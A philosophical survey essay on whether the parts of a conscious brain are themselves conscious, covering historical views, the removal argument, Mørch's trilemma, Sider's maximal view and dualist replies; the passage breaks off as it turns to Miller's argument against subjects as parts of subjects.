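# Whether the parts of a conscious system are themselves conscious: the divisibility problem for consciousness

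## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The divisibility problem for consciousness is the question of whether a conscious thing has parts that are also conscious. A thing is conscious, or sentient, if there is something it is like to be that thing, as there is for a person with a toothache but presumably not for a spoon. "Sentient" is the usual word when the topic is pleasure and pain. The problem belongs to the philosophy of mind, but it also bears on neuroscience, because most scientific theories tie consciousness to some condition that a brain meets, and very often many parts of the brain meet the same condition.

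Suppose a woman is awake with a headache, and her brain is conscious. The parts of her brain include its left hemisphere, all of it except one particular neuron, and that neuron. Does the left hemisphere have a headache? Does the brain minus one neuron have one, in addition to the whole brain? Does the neuron feel anything at all?

These questions are about the parts as they are now, in place and working with the rest. Whether a part would be conscious if a surgeon took the rest away is a different question, and the answers may differ. Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, illustrates this with a house. Everything except one window would have been a house if the builders had never put that window in. Since they did, it is only most of a house. If consciousness works the same way, the brain minus one neuron could have everything it needs to be conscious alone and still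 not be conscious now. The removal argument for conscious parts tries to show that a part that would be conscious alone is already conscious, by asking what difference one neuron could make.

### Three claims

Someone who thinks that parts of a brain are conscious could have any of three claims in mind.

- The large-part claim: some big proper parts of a conscious brain are conscious, such as the brain minus one neuron. (A proper part of a thing is any part that is not the whole of it.)
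- The all-sizes claim: a conscious system has conscious parts at every scale.
- The smallest-parts claim: every piece of matter below some size is conscious. Panpsychists, who think that the basic constituents of the physical world have some simple form of consciousness, typically hold this about fundamental particles.

The large-part claim can be true while the smallest-parts claim is false. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a brain structure that distributes information among many specialised modules through a central hub. Mørch (2025) points out in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap* that this structure still fits the description without one of its neurons, without a different one, or without two. If fitting the description is enough for consciousness, a vast number of large parts are conscious. A single neuron has no hub or modules, so the theory doesn't imply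 that it is conscious.

The reverse is possible too. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, mention panpsychists who hold that particles and human beings are conscious while rocks and most other composite things are not. Such a panpsychist could say that every particle in the woman's head is conscious and so is her whole brain, but nothing of intermediate size is, not even the brain minus one neuron. This view is odd, and its defender would have to explain why the last neuron matters so much, but it contains no contradiction.

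The all-sizes claim entails the large-part claim, since "nearly all of it" is one of the scales. The other two claims together don't entail the all-sizes claim, because particles and near-whole brains could be conscious while neurons were not. The all-sizes claim doesn't entail the smallest-parts claim either, because it requires only some conscious parts at each scale, while the smallest-parts claim covers every particle. A person can accept all three. In *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (The Brains Blog, 2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that panpsychists should count every composite of conscious matter as conscious, including a table, the air in a room and the solar system.

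So finding panpsychism absurd doesn't settle whether the brain minus one neuron is conscious, and a good argument that it is conscious doesn't support the claim that electrons are.

### Water and clocks

Some properties pass down from a thing to its parts. *The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) notes that splitting a large portion of water leaves water on both sides, but splitting a computer monitor leaves no monitors. Being water passes down only as far as the molecule, since half a water molecule is not water. Having mass passes down further, to the electrons. Being a working clock does not pass down to half a clock or to a gear, since neither keeps time.

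The dispute over conscious parts is about which of these consciousness resembles. But the clock example involves two different reasons why a part can lack a property that the whole has. The gear is not a clock because it lacks the rest of the works. The clock minus a speck of paint on its back has all the works and keeps perfect time, but nobody would say there are two clocks on the wall. It doesn't count as a clock only because it is part of a slightly larger one. Sider calls properties of this kind maximal, meaning roughly that large parts of a thing that has the property do not have it themselves. Being a house is maximal, and so is being a cat, since a cat minus its tail is not a second cat. Being a rock is also maximal, since a big rock contains plenty of rock-shaped regions, each an exact duplicate of some smaller rock lying by itself, and none of them is a rock.

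If a single neuron in the woman's brain is not conscious, the likely reason is that, like the gear, it lacks the works. The brain minus one neuron can hardly lack them, so if it is not conscious, that must be because it is part of something larger that is. Sider holds that consciousness is maximal in this way. The hemisphere is harder to classify because how much of the works it contains is partly an empirical question. It is easy to believe that being a clock is maximal, since little depends on how people count clocks. It is much less obvious whether having a headache could be maximal, and much of the disagreement is about that.

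### Subjects and experiences

A subject is whatever has an experience. Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, a thesis defending the possibility that a conscious being's experiences arise from those of its parts, applies the word to anything that it is like something to be. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use it more narrowly, for the widest possible bundle of experiences that belong together. If a man tastes cake and warm tea while remembering his childhood, all in one field of experience, then a single subject has the taste, the warmth and the memory. That definition suits their question of whether subjects always come in whole numbers, but it would prejudge whether the parts of a conscious system are conscious. If a hemisphere had some of the whole brain's experiences and no others, its bundle would not be the widest, so by definition it would not be a subject. Roelofs's wider sense is better here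 because it leaves the question open.

Phenomenal unity is the relation that makes experiences belong together. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, define it as holding between two conscious states when there is something unified it is like to be in both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of a driver at a red light who enjoys the warmth of the steering wheel while hearing a song on the radio. There is something it is like to feel the wheel, something it is like to hear the song, and something it is like to do both together. If one driver felt the wheel and another heard the song, there would be no joint experience.

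Phenomenal unity differs from access unity. Two states have access unity when the same systems in a person can use the contents of both, as when the driver reports the warmth and the song in one sentence. The two kinds of unity usually occur together, but only access can be observed in behaviour. An experimenter who finds that a patient cannot report two things jointly therefore needs a further argument that the patient no longer experiences them jointly.

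A token experience is one particular occurrence of an experience, rather than a kind of experience. Two people with the same sort of headache have two token headaches. If the woman's brain and her left hemisphere both have a headache, there may be two tokens in her head, or one token that both share.

Overlapping subjects are subjects that share some of their physical parts. A conscious brain and its conscious hemisphere would overlap because one contains the other. Two brains joined by a shared bridge of tissue might overlap without either containing the other. Mørch instead defines overlap in terms of experiences, as when some but not all of one subject's token experiences also belong to another subject. Inferring shared experiences from shared tissue requires an argument, so it helps to distinguish the two kinds of overlap.

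The divisibility problem is about parts that have experiences, which is different from the harmless idea that an experience has parts. The driver's total experience includes a visual portion, which includes a patch of red. As Roelofs remarks, nobody infers from this that there is an extra subject conscious of only the visual portion.

The question also has a trivial answer if "conscious" is used loosely. Every part of a conscious brain could be called conscious because it belongs to something conscious, and a football crowd could be called conscious because the people in it are. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, distinguishes both of these senses from being conscious as a whole, or in one's own right. Panpsychists typically regard a table as consisting of conscious particles without being conscious itself, and a neuron may contribute to a conscious brain without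 having any point of view. As Mørch observes, overlap between conscious things is trivial in the loose senses, because any composite conscious thing has parts that belong to a conscious whole. The three claims are about being conscious as a whole. On this reading, not even every panpsychist accepts the smallest-parts claim without exception, since some think that particles lose their separate consciousness when they fuse into a larger mind.

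### Aristotle, Descartes and Kant

The oldest of the classic discussions, in Aristotle's *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), starts from insects cut in two. Aristotle took it as an observed fact that plants and certain insects go on living after being divided, and that both segments of such an insect can sense and move for a time. By "soul" he meant the powers that make a body a living one, such as feeding, sensing and moving, so he concluded that each segment has a soul of the same kind as the whole insect had. In his view, the segment soon dies only because it lacks the organs to maintain itself. He also inferred that a segment with sensation must have pleasure and pain, and therefore desire.

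Aristotle says that before a plant is cut, its soul is "actually one, potentially many", and he treats insects as a similar case. So the rear half of an intact insect does not yet have a soul of its own, but would if it were cut off. Sider gives the same answer about the house and its window. Aristotle does not argue in this passage against the rival view that several souls were there all along. His evidence is also weaker than he supposed, because a severed segment might recoil from a touch without feeling anything.

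In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), Descartes argues that the mind is different from the body because body is always divisible while the mind is "utterly indivisible". He gives three reasons for thinking the mind indivisible. When he looks inward, he cannot distinguish any parts. Losing a foot or an arm takes nothing away from the mind. And willing, understanding and sensing are not parts of the mind, since one and the same mind does all three. In the synopsis to the *Meditations*, reprinted in Evergreen State College's *Life and Consciousness*, he adds that nobody can conceive of half a mind, though one can conceive of half of any body.

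Descartes's reasons for thinking the mind indivisible are not equally strong. Amputation shows at most that a foot is no part of the mind, and the loss of brain tissue would be a better test. Failing to notice parts by introspection is compatible with having them, since introspection does not reveal neurons either. The remark about one mind with several powers is better, but it counts against treating the powers as separate minds and does not address the hemispheres. For anyone who thinks, against Descartes, that the brain is what is conscious, his premises pose a puzzle instead of supporting his conclusion, because the brain can plainly be halved.

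Rozemond (2016), in *Divisibility*, notes that Descartes never calls the mind "simple". In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant attacked the stronger claim that the soul is a simple substance with no parts of any kind. He first gives the argument for it in its best form, calling it the Achilles of its kind. On this argument, if a composite thing thinks, each part holds a part of the thought, and only all the parts together hold the whole. But if each word of a verse is given to a different being, none of them has the verse, and neither does the collection. So whatever thinks a whole thought must be simple.

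Kant replies that nobody can prove the crucial step, that a unified thought requires a simple subject. As far as concepts alone can show, the unity of a complex thought is collective and might belong to many substances acting together, as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. Experience cannot prove the step either, because it never shows that something is necessary. Kant thinks the step is tempting because people represent a thinking being by putting themselves in its place, and the "I" that accompanies their thoughts has no inner complexity. But this "I" is simple only because the representation is almost empty, so its simplicity does not show that the subject itself is simple.

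Kant also argues that even a simple soul might not differ from whatever underlies matter, but this relies on the doctrine that matter is mere appearance, which few people now accept. The main reply does not depend on that doctrine. It shows that the unity of thought does not rule out a composite thinker, though it leaves open how the parts produce that unity and whether any of them thinks. The verse argument was aimed at thoughts scattered in fragments. It is a serious difficulty for panpsychists who want to build one mind out of many tiny experiences, but it hardly applies to the brain minus one neuron, which would hold practically the whole verse.

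Roelofs divides the modern descendants of the indivisibility idea into three theses. According to Experiential Simplicity, a conscious subject cannot have parts. According to Anti-Nesting, it cannot have parts that are themselves subjects. According to Anti-Combination, the experiences of its parts, together with the relations among them, cannot explain the subject's own experiences. Simplicity entails Anti-Nesting, which entails Anti-Combination, but not the reverse. Anyone who holds that brains are conscious must reject Simplicity but can still accept Anti-Nesting, which implies that a conscious brain has no conscious parts of any size. Mørch counts Hilary Putnam and Ned Block among those who dismissed overlapping consciousness as counterintuitive, and adds that relatively few people have tried to support the intuition with an argument.

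## The argument that a brain minus one neuron is also conscious

Suppose that the woman with the headache has an unremarkable neuron, N, somewhere in her cortex. Suppose also that a laboratory holds a copy of everything in her brain except N, matching it atom for atom and alive in a vat. A computer sends the copy whatever signals it needs, including the ones N would have sent, so the activity in the vat matches the activity in her head. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, rests the case for conscious parts on two premises, which come to this:

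1. The copy is conscious.
2. Exact duplicates are alike in whether they are conscious.

The part of the woman's brain that leaves out N is an exact duplicate of the copy, so that part is conscious too, even while N is in place. Philosophers disagree about whether the thing that has her headache is the whole woman or only her brain. The brain minus N is neither of these, so on either view there are at least two conscious subjects in her chair.

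It is hard to deny that the copy is conscious, since people lose single neurons without losing consciousness and the copy lacks only one cell of a complete working brain. Some philosophers hold that experiences depend on a history of contact with the world, so a brain that had always been in a vat might not see red as others do. Cutter answers that the copy could be a brain recently removed from a living body, with the right history. The computer keeps the copy matching the part for as long as one likes. If a surgeon simply destroyed N, the neurons around it would stop receiving its signals and would soon fire differently from how they did while N was working.

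Most of the dispute is about the premise that duplicates are alike. Its supporters think that consciousness is intrinsic, meaning that any exact duplicate of a thing must share it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, compares height with being the tallest person in the room. Changing a man's surroundings alone can't change his height, but he stops being the tallest if a taller man walks in. Consciousness seems more like height. Surroundings constantly affect it, but only by changing the brain, as when a lack of oxygen makes people pass out. If a miracle removed the oxygen and left the brain exactly as it was, Mørch argues, the person would stay conscious.

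The same reasoning applies to N. N affects its neighbours by sending them signals, but the copy gets the same signals from the computer. The vat lacks only N itself, and it is hard to see how the mere presence of one cell could stop all the others from having an experience.

### The same reasoning with clouds, fingers and hemispheres

*The problem of the many* (Unger, 1980) first made the puzzle well known, using clouds as the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, Peter Geach published a similar puzzle in the same year. A cloud consists of droplets that thin out gradually towards its edge. Two collections of these droplets might differ only in that one includes a stray droplet on the far left and the other includes one on the far right. They have the same number of droplets, and neither is a better candidate for being the cloud. There are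 so many such pairs of stray droplets that millions of collections are equally good candidates, so there seem to be either millions of clouds or none.

Human bodies also lack exact boundaries, since it is unclear whether loose hairs and half-absorbed nutrients are parts of them. Unger's *The Mental Problems of the Many* (2004) applied the same reasoning to minds. If a body or a brain is the thing that thinks, and billions of overlapping bodies or brains in one chair have equal claims to be the thinker, then billions of thinkers are sitting there, a conclusion Unger found incredible.

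Unger's candidates are on a par, and none is clearly the whole of which the others are parts, whereas the brain minus N is plainly part of the whole brain. So if only one of the two can be conscious, the whole brain is the obvious choice.

Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, uses an accident instead of a vat. A person, P, slices off her left index finger. At the first instant afterwards, her atoms are arranged just as they were a moment before, when they made up only most of her. P is conscious after the accident. So if the atoms and their arrangement settle whether the thing they compose is conscious, everything but the finger was already conscious before the accident. Because someone might object that blood starts clotting, Merricks offers a version in which a single atom of the finger vanishes and the rest has had no time to react. This version requires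 us to judge whether something is conscious at one instant, which is awkward if experiences take time. The computer in Cutter's version avoids this difficulty.

Merricks denies that a person minus one finger is conscious. If it were, the person minus a tooth and the person minus a toe would be conscious too, and Merricks refuses to accept a "mighty host" of conscious objects sitting in one chair. He thinks the mistake is to assume that an object's atoms determine whether it is conscious.

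In 2017, Jonathan Simon applied the argument to structures within the brain. As Mørch reports, Simon pointed out that the structures neuroscientific theories identify with consciousness overlap with slightly smaller and larger structures of the same kind. Simon concluded that physicalism, the view that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical, must be false, and Cutter agrees.

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, applies the same reasoning to patients who remain conscious after surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere. If the surviving hemisphere is conscious after the operation, and consciousness depends only on a thing's own physical properties, then it was also conscious before the operation. Blackmon extends this to smaller losses and concludes that an ordinary brain hosts a great number of minds, many of them overlapping.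 Real patients give much stronger support for the first premise than a thought experiment about a brain in a vat. But the surviving hemisphere matches its earlier state less closely than it would in the vat case, because no surgeon can keep it exactly as it was.

### How many parts, and how large

The argument works equally well for any neuron, not just N. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so there are about 86 billion conscious parts that each lack exactly one neuron, around ten times the number of people alive.

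For parts that lack two neurons, there are 86 billion ways to choose one and one fewer to choose the other, and the order makes no difference:

(8.6 × 10^10)² / 2 ≈ 3.7 × 10^21

A human brain has about 10^32 parts that lack exactly three neurons. Finding that most of the brain is irrelevant to consciousness would not help much, because a region of ten billion neurons still has 10^10 parts that lack one neuron and about 5 × 10^19 that lack two.

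These numbers are large, but they all concern parts that are almost the whole brain, and the argument alone supports only the large-part claim. The premise about duplicates implies that a part is conscious if its copy is, but we need independent reasons to think the copy is conscious. How plausible that is depends on the size of the part. It is close to certain for the brain minus one neuron, and for a hemisphere it depends on what happens to patients. If the copy were a single neuron, alive in a dish with a computer supplying its inputs, only someone who already believed that neurons are conscious would expect it to have any experience. Removing neurons repeatedly raises the question of where consciousness would run out, but each removal needs its own reason to think that what remains would be conscious alone.

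If duplicates are alike in how they feel as well as in whether they feel anything, the brain minus N has the same kind of headache as the copy in the vat, and that headache is presumably almost exactly like the woman's.

### Mørch's trilemma

Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has to reject something that leads to it. Mørch argues that, on almost any theory of consciousness, the following three claims cannot all be true:

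- Intrinsicality: consciousness is an intrinsic property.
- Non-Overlap: conscious systems do not overlap with other conscious systems.
- Reductionism: more fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

Physicalists accept Reductionism, since they think being conscious consists in having certain physical properties. Panpsychists who think human experience consists of tiny experiences related in the right way accept it too.

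To see why the claims conflict, suppose that Reductionism and global workspace theory are both true, so that being conscious consists in having a global workspace. A workspace minus one neuron is still a workspace, so overlapping systems are conscious and Non-Overlap is false. The theorist can save Non-Overlap by adding that only the largest workspace is conscious. But whether a workspace is the largest depends on whether neurons outside it combine with it to form a larger one, so Intrinsicality is false. The theorist can keep both Non-Overlap and Intrinsicality by saying that the workspace causes consciousness but does not constitute it, but then Reductionism is false.

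The same problem arises for very different theories. The Orch-OR theory of Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose ties consciousness to coordinated quantum collapses inside neurons. If one collapse is left out, the rest usually form another coordinated set. Merricks had already raised the conflict for whole persons and their fingers. Mørch shows that it also arises for the brain structures that scientists propose as the basis of consciousness, so a theorist cannot avoid it by saying that fingers are irrelevant.

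The three claims conflict only because physical conditions for consciousness tolerate small changes in whatever meets them. Mørch grants that consciousness could avoid the conflict if it were a fundamental physical property like charge or spin, but no current theory identifies human consciousness with one. The other possible way to avoid it is a condition so strict that adding or removing a neuron always changes whether the system is conscious.

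### Exact sizes and smallest systems

One intolerant condition would be an exact size, such as a rule that only workspaces of exactly fifty billion neurons are conscious. A conscious workspace would then have no conscious parts, since every part is smaller, and its size would not depend on anything outside it. Mørch objects that brains differ from one another, and that a single brain differs from one conscious state to the next. No exact figure could fit all conscious people, or even one person through an ordinary day.

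A more promising idea is that only the smallest workspace is conscious, meaning one with no smaller workspace inside it. This condition is intrinsic because it depends only on the system's own parts. Mørch considers a small child whose brain contains a workspace just big enough for consciousness. Unless development breaks up that workspace, it becomes part of a larger one, which on this view is not conscious. The child's experience would then stay as limited as it was at the start, whereas a child's consciousness actually becomes richer as the brain develops.

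Mørch treats both kinds of rule as securing at least Non-Overlap, but in general they only prevent one conscious system from being inside another. Suppose that any two of three connected units, A, B and C, are enough for consciousness. The smallest qualifying systems are A with B, B with C, and A with C, and each overlaps the other two. A rule that requires exactly two units picks out the same three systems. In a brain, a qualifying set of exactly fifty billion neurons would typically overlap with vast numbers of others that differ from it by one swapped neuron.

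### Consciousness as a maximal property

Sider rejects Intrinsicality. If being conscious is a maximal property, as being a house is, the brain minus N fails to be conscious solely because it is part of something larger that is conscious. Integrated information theory has a similar rule, the exclusion postulate, but it picks out the most integrated system instead of the largest.

Merricks defended Intrinsicality by noting that a conscious being could be the only thing in existence, as a solipsist imagines, whereas nothing could be three feet from a dog if it were alone. Sider replies that a rock could also be the only thing in existence, yet being a rock is maximal and so depends on a thing's surroundings. So a property isn't shown to be intrinsic by the fact that something with that property could exist alone.

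Sider also asks what evidence anyone has that a person minus a finger is not conscious. People normally judge consciousness by behaviour and anatomy, and this large part of a person passes both tests, since it shares her brain and "speaks" and "laughs" whenever she does. Sider infers that people exclude it because their concept of consciousness lets only the largest candidate in the vicinity count as conscious.

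People may count each person as one conscious being because they count in order to talk to others, feed them and seat them, and for these purposes nobody needs to consider the part of a person that is everything but a finger. If so, their habit of counting one is not evidence about whether that part feels anything.

Sider also imagines a world that contains nothing but a duplicate of the person minus the finger. The duplicate would surely be conscious, because it has a working brain and is not part of anything larger. If consciousness were intrinsic, the original part, which is still attached to the finger, would be conscious too. Sider holds that it is not, and concludes that consciousness is not intrinsic. This reverses the removal argument. Both sides agree that the isolated duplicate is conscious, but they disagree over whether to be more confident that duplicates are alike in consciousness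 or that the attached part feels nothing.

Cutter objects that the parts the maximal view excludes could still be as badly off as if they were in pain. On Sider's account, to be conscious is to be in an intrinsic state, which he calls consciousness*, and not to be part of anything else in that state. The brain minus N meets the first condition and fails only the second. If the woman's headache becomes excruciating, the brain minus N is intrinsically just like something in excruciating pain. Cutter argues that the intrinsic state is what makes pain bad for whoever has it, so it is just as bad for the brain minus N, whether or not the word "pain" applies.

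How far this objection succeeds depends on whether there is anything it is like to have consciousness*. If there is, the part has a point of view and can feel pain, and Sider has only declined to call it conscious. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, reads Sider this way, because Sider concedes that one atom could not make the difference between a full range of human experience and the consciousness of a doorknob. Segal adds that one could then repeat the whole argument with "conscious*" in place of "conscious".

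If there is nothing it is like to be the brain minus N, Cutter's moral objection loses much of its force, because a part that feels nothing is not suffering. But then it would acquire a complete human experience the moment N ceased to exist, before anything in it had changed. In a follow-up note to the original argument, Merricks (1998) points out that giving up Intrinsicality does not explain why such a tiny physical difference should go with a difference in consciousness.

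So the maximal view is coherent, but it either implies the substance of the large-part claim or implies that an entire mental life depends on the mere presence of one cell. Defining consciousness as maximal gives no reason to believe the second.

The view also requires exactly one largest conscious thing. A brain has no sharp boundary, so Unger's problem returns for the whole brain, since many systems may be equally good candidates for that role. Mørch thinks a precisely defined condition could avoid this, but, as Simon pointed out, a precise condition still allows ties. Two partly overlapping systems could score exactly the same. One could stipulate that tied systems are all unconscious and that the next-highest-scoring system is conscious instead, but this is arbitrary. One could also accept a little overlap in rare cases, but that means giving up the claim that overlap is impossible.

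### One mind for many brains

Dualists reject Reductionism. They think consciousness is something over and above the physical, connected to brains by laws of nature. Unger recommends taking seriously one version, substance dualism, on which the subject is a non-physical mind. Billions of overlapping brains in one chair may each be enough to sustain a mind, but each would sustain the same mind, and none of the brains is itself conscious. Cutter calls this a benign case of overdetermination, in which one effect has many sufficient causes.

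Cutter also describes a dualism without souls, the dual-aspect theory, on which a physical thing such as a human animal has both physical and irreducible conscious properties. A law of nature could make consciousness arise only in the largest thing that meets some physical condition, so that the whole woman would be conscious and the brain minus N would not. This applies Sider's idea to the cause of consciousness instead of to consciousness itself. The woman's pain would still be an intrinsic property, and the brain minus N would have nothing like it, so the complaint about excluded parts no longer applies. Cutter suggests that if many candidates qualify equally, the law could select one at random.

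Cutter thinks this is less arbitrary than letting one cell's presence decide everything, because causing a difference is not the same as constituting it. One more straw can cause a camel's back to break, but it would be absurd to say that the difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine consists merely in something microscopic. Likewise, a tiny physical difference could cause a large difference in consciousness, but could not constitute it.

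Dualism alone doesn't guarantee that there is only one mind in the chair. A law that gave each of the overlapping brains its own soul would produce billions of souls. Bynoe and Jones, in *Solitude without Souls*, show that Unger needs an extra principle, roughly that things which almost coincide all sustain the same mind. The only reason to believe this principle is that it gives the right number of minds. They then show that a materialist could similarly propose that there are material objects called Experiencers, that each of the overlapping human bodies in the chair is part of the same Experiencer, and that only Experiencers have experiences in their own right. This also yields one subject, without souls, though it still conflicts with the view that the smallest physical things and their arrangement settle everything else. So the solution depends on letting many bodies share one subject,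 and on adding a principle to ensure that they do, rather than on souls being immaterial.

Dualism has another cost, which Mørch considers its most serious. When the woman reaches for an aspirin, her movement has physical causes in her muscles and neurons, and there is good reason to think that these are sufficient, as they are for other physical events. If her headache is non-physical, it seems to play no part in causing the movement. She would have reached for the aspirin even without the pain, provided that her neurons had done the same things. This is epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no physical effects, and Mørch finds it at least as hard to believe as overlapping or extrinsic consciousness. A dualist can say that the headache is a second sufficient cause of the movement, but most philosophers dismiss this as ad hoc. Or the dualist can deny that the physical causes are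 sufficient, but this goes against what Sider calls the unrivalled success of the physics of the small.

Mørch suggests rejecting Reductionism without accepting standard dualism, at least for integrated information theory. On the fusion view, the simple experiences of particles merge into one large experience when a brain is in the right condition, and the particles stop having experiences of their own. The large experience then takes over the causal role that the small ones had. Mørch admits that this requires panpsychism or something close to it, as well as fundamental laws of fusion for which there is no sign in physics.

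Dualism is the most thorough way to guarantee a single subject, but it also requires the largest concession. It makes sense only for someone who is more certain that there is only one subject where we see one person than that physical causes are enough to make that person reach for an aspirin.

### Denying the parts or accepting the subjects

One could stop the argument earlier by denying that "the brain minus N" refers to any object. On this view, neurons exist, but not every collection of neurons makes up a further object. Cutter considers several versions of this view.

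If there are no composite objects, there are no brain parts, but there are no brains or human beings either, and then it is unclear what could have the headache. If only the objects of common sense exist, there are brains but no brains minus a neuron. But hemispheres are also objects of common sense, and a hemisphere in a vat could plausibly be conscious, so the same argument would apply to hemispheres. If the only composite objects are living organisms, as Peter van Inwagen holds, the woman in the chair exists but her brain and its hemispheres do not. Cutter concedes that this view probably avoids every version of the problem, but objects that it is neither common sense nor a simple principle.

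Scientific theories of consciousness make all these replies less appealing. Theorists state the conditions for consciousness in terms of systems of interacting neurons. The neurons other than N interact in the required way, whether or not a philosopher classes them as one object. A theorist who denies that this system is conscious still has to explain why.

The remaining option is to reject Non-Overlap and accept that there are an enormous number of subjects in the chair. Blackmon accepts this, at least on the assumption that consciousness depends only on a thing's own physical properties. Cutter thinks the belief in a single subject is better known than the premises of any argument against it. He also makes the more cautious claim that there are not many beings in the chair with rich experiences like the woman's, which is compatible with the panpsychist view that her particles have very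 simple experiences.

But it is not obvious how anyone could know even the cautious claim. The woman could not find other subjects by looking inward, because she is not aware of their experiences as theirs. If the brain minus N has a point of view, it also has the impression of being alone. We would therefore expect her to have that impression whether or not it is true. Still, the belief that she is alone is natural, and rejecting it would upset the way we ordinarily count pleasure and pain in moral reasoning.

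If there are many subjects, it is also unclear what each of them means by "I". Some philosophers think the overlapping candidates share a single thought, in which "I" refers indiscriminately to all of them. Segal objects with a case in which God announces that he will destroy every candidate in the woman's chair except number 45, by removing the few particles that belong to the others but not to it. It seems she could sensibly hope to be number 45, but that hope would make little sense if "I" referred to all the candidates. Segal also argues that if each candidate can think about itself alone, a materialist cannot get back to one subject by saying it is vague which of them "I" refers to. Someone who accepts many subjects could reply that the hope is confused, because a few particles at the edge make no difference to her experience and somebody with all her memories will get up from the chair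 anyway. That is a reasonable reply about survival, but it does not settle whether each candidate can think about itself alone.

### Many clouds and many minds

A familiar reply is that the puzzle isn't specific to minds. The same reasoning implies that there are millions of clouds or tables where people see one, yet nobody takes this as a reason to think tables are immaterial. On this view, whatever explains why there is one table should also explain why there is one subject.

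There are several explanations of why we count one ordinary object, such as a cloud, where many overlapping collections of particles seem to qualify. David Lewis suggested that people ordinarily count almost identical things as one, so a million nearly coinciding clouds count as a single cloud. Others hold that the word "cloud" is vague. Each way of making it precise selects exactly one collection of droplets, so it is true that there is one cloud even though no particular collection is definitely the cloud. Van Inwagen, who denies that tables and clouds exist, holds that a tree or a dog is itself a vague object, because some particles are neither definitely part of it nor definitely not part of it.

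Segal argues that the appeals to vagueness fail for consciousness. Something can be a borderline case of a cloud, but there is either something it is like to be a thing or there is not, and even a dim experience is an experience. If each candidate is definitely conscious or definitely not, and one of them is definitely conscious, it is hard to deny that candidates differing from it by a particle are conscious too. Segal names Eric Schwitzgebel and Geoffrey Hall among the physicalists who reject this reasoning because they think consciousness has borderline cases.

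Segal's other argument does not depend on that dispute. Even if "conscious" were vague, nothing in its meaning prevents two overlapping things from both being conscious, just as nothing in the meaning of "blue" prevents a blue wall from having blue parts. "Person" may be different, because its meaning may rule out a large part of a person being another person. Sider mentions a variant of the maximal view on which thousands of things in the chair are conscious but only one is a conscious being, because "being" is a word like "house". He finds the difference between the two versions unimportant, but it is crucial for the divisibility problem, because on the variant the large-part claim is true even though there is only one person in the chair.

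Unger contrasts tasting chocolate with digesting it. Saying that billions of overlapping digestive systems are digesting the same piece of chocolate is odd but not disturbing, but it is disturbing to think that billions of subjects are each tasting it. Cutter's explanation is that being a table, unlike being in pain, makes no difference to how well things go for the table. We can therefore harmlessly say that the kitchen contains a million things that are almost tables, but not that the chair contains a million things that are almost in agony.

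The comparison with clouds removes one source of resistance. Overlapping objects of the same general kind are everywhere, so the number of conscious parts is not by itself a reason to think that the argument went wrong. But once someone knows where all the droplets are, whether to say that there is one cloud or a million is only a choice of words, and whether the brain minus N has a headache does not seem to be. A physicalist can still insist that the two cases are alike, because there is one lot of neural activity in the woman's head and many ways of drawing a line around it, so it would be a mistake to count a headache for each line. That reply works only if all the overlapping subjects have the same token headache.

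## Whether two subjects can share one experience

A physicalist who compares minds with clouds needs the whole brain and the brain minus N to share a single token headache. Many philosophers think this is impossible, because an experience seems to belong to its subject more intimately than a coat belongs to its owner. It is hard to see how anything other than the woman could have her headache.

Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, considers two reasons for thinking that an experience can have only one subject. The first is that an experience is plausibly an instance of a property, and we normally count instances by which things have the property and when. Two blue cups have two instances of blueness, so two subjects with headaches should have two headaches. Roelofs replies that this way of counting fails when one thing is part of another.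 If a car's roof has a scratch, so does the car, but there is only one scratch. If conjoined twins share a liver that is breaking down alcohol, both twins are breaking down alcohol, but it happens only once. And if a man weighs 60 kilograms, so do his head, torso and limbs taken together, but the man and these parts don't weigh 120 kilograms in total.

The other reason is privacy. Only the woman can know her headache directly, by having it, and this seems to distinguish experiences from tables, which anyone can inspect. Roelofs thinks privacy requires only that two subjects with no parts in common can't have the same experience. The brain minus N contains almost everything involved in producing the headache, so privacy in this sense doesn't rule out its sharing the headache with her.

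These replies show that sharing breaks no general rule about properties or privacy, but not that experiences are in fact like scratches. *Putting our minds together*, a discussion of Roelofs's later book on composite minds, objects that when a member of a group has a visual experience, the group only "partly" has it, in the sense that one of its parts does. This is very different from the group itself having the experience. Similarly, a room does not have a headache just because the woman in it does. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that experiences automatically pass from parts to wholes. It matters less here, because the removal argument gives a separate reason to think that both the whole brain and the brain minus N have headaches. The remaining question is whether they share one headache or have two.

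### Two views of what a subject is

The strongest argument against sharing depends on what a subject is. Mørch distinguishes two views. On the substantive view, which philosophers usually associate with Descartes, a subject is a thing in its own right, distinct from its experiences. It may be like a container that holds them, or a substance they belong to as a colour belongs to a cloth.

On the deflationary or "bundle" view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, a subject is only a bundle of experiences. The woman's headache and a stranger's itch do not make up a subject, so something must tie the experiences in a bundle together, and the obvious candidate is phenomenal unity. The bundle view therefore explains why there is one subject by the unity of the experiences, whereas on the substantive view the woman's experiences are unified because one subject has them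 all.

On the substantive view, one headache could belong to two subjects. The woman would not notice, because access to her headache would not give her access to whatever else has it. Sharing is a problem on the bundle view.

### The contradiction

Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, developed the argument as a problem for cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole has a mind from which human minds derive. But the argument does not depend on the size of the minds, and Mørch extends it to every theory of consciousness.

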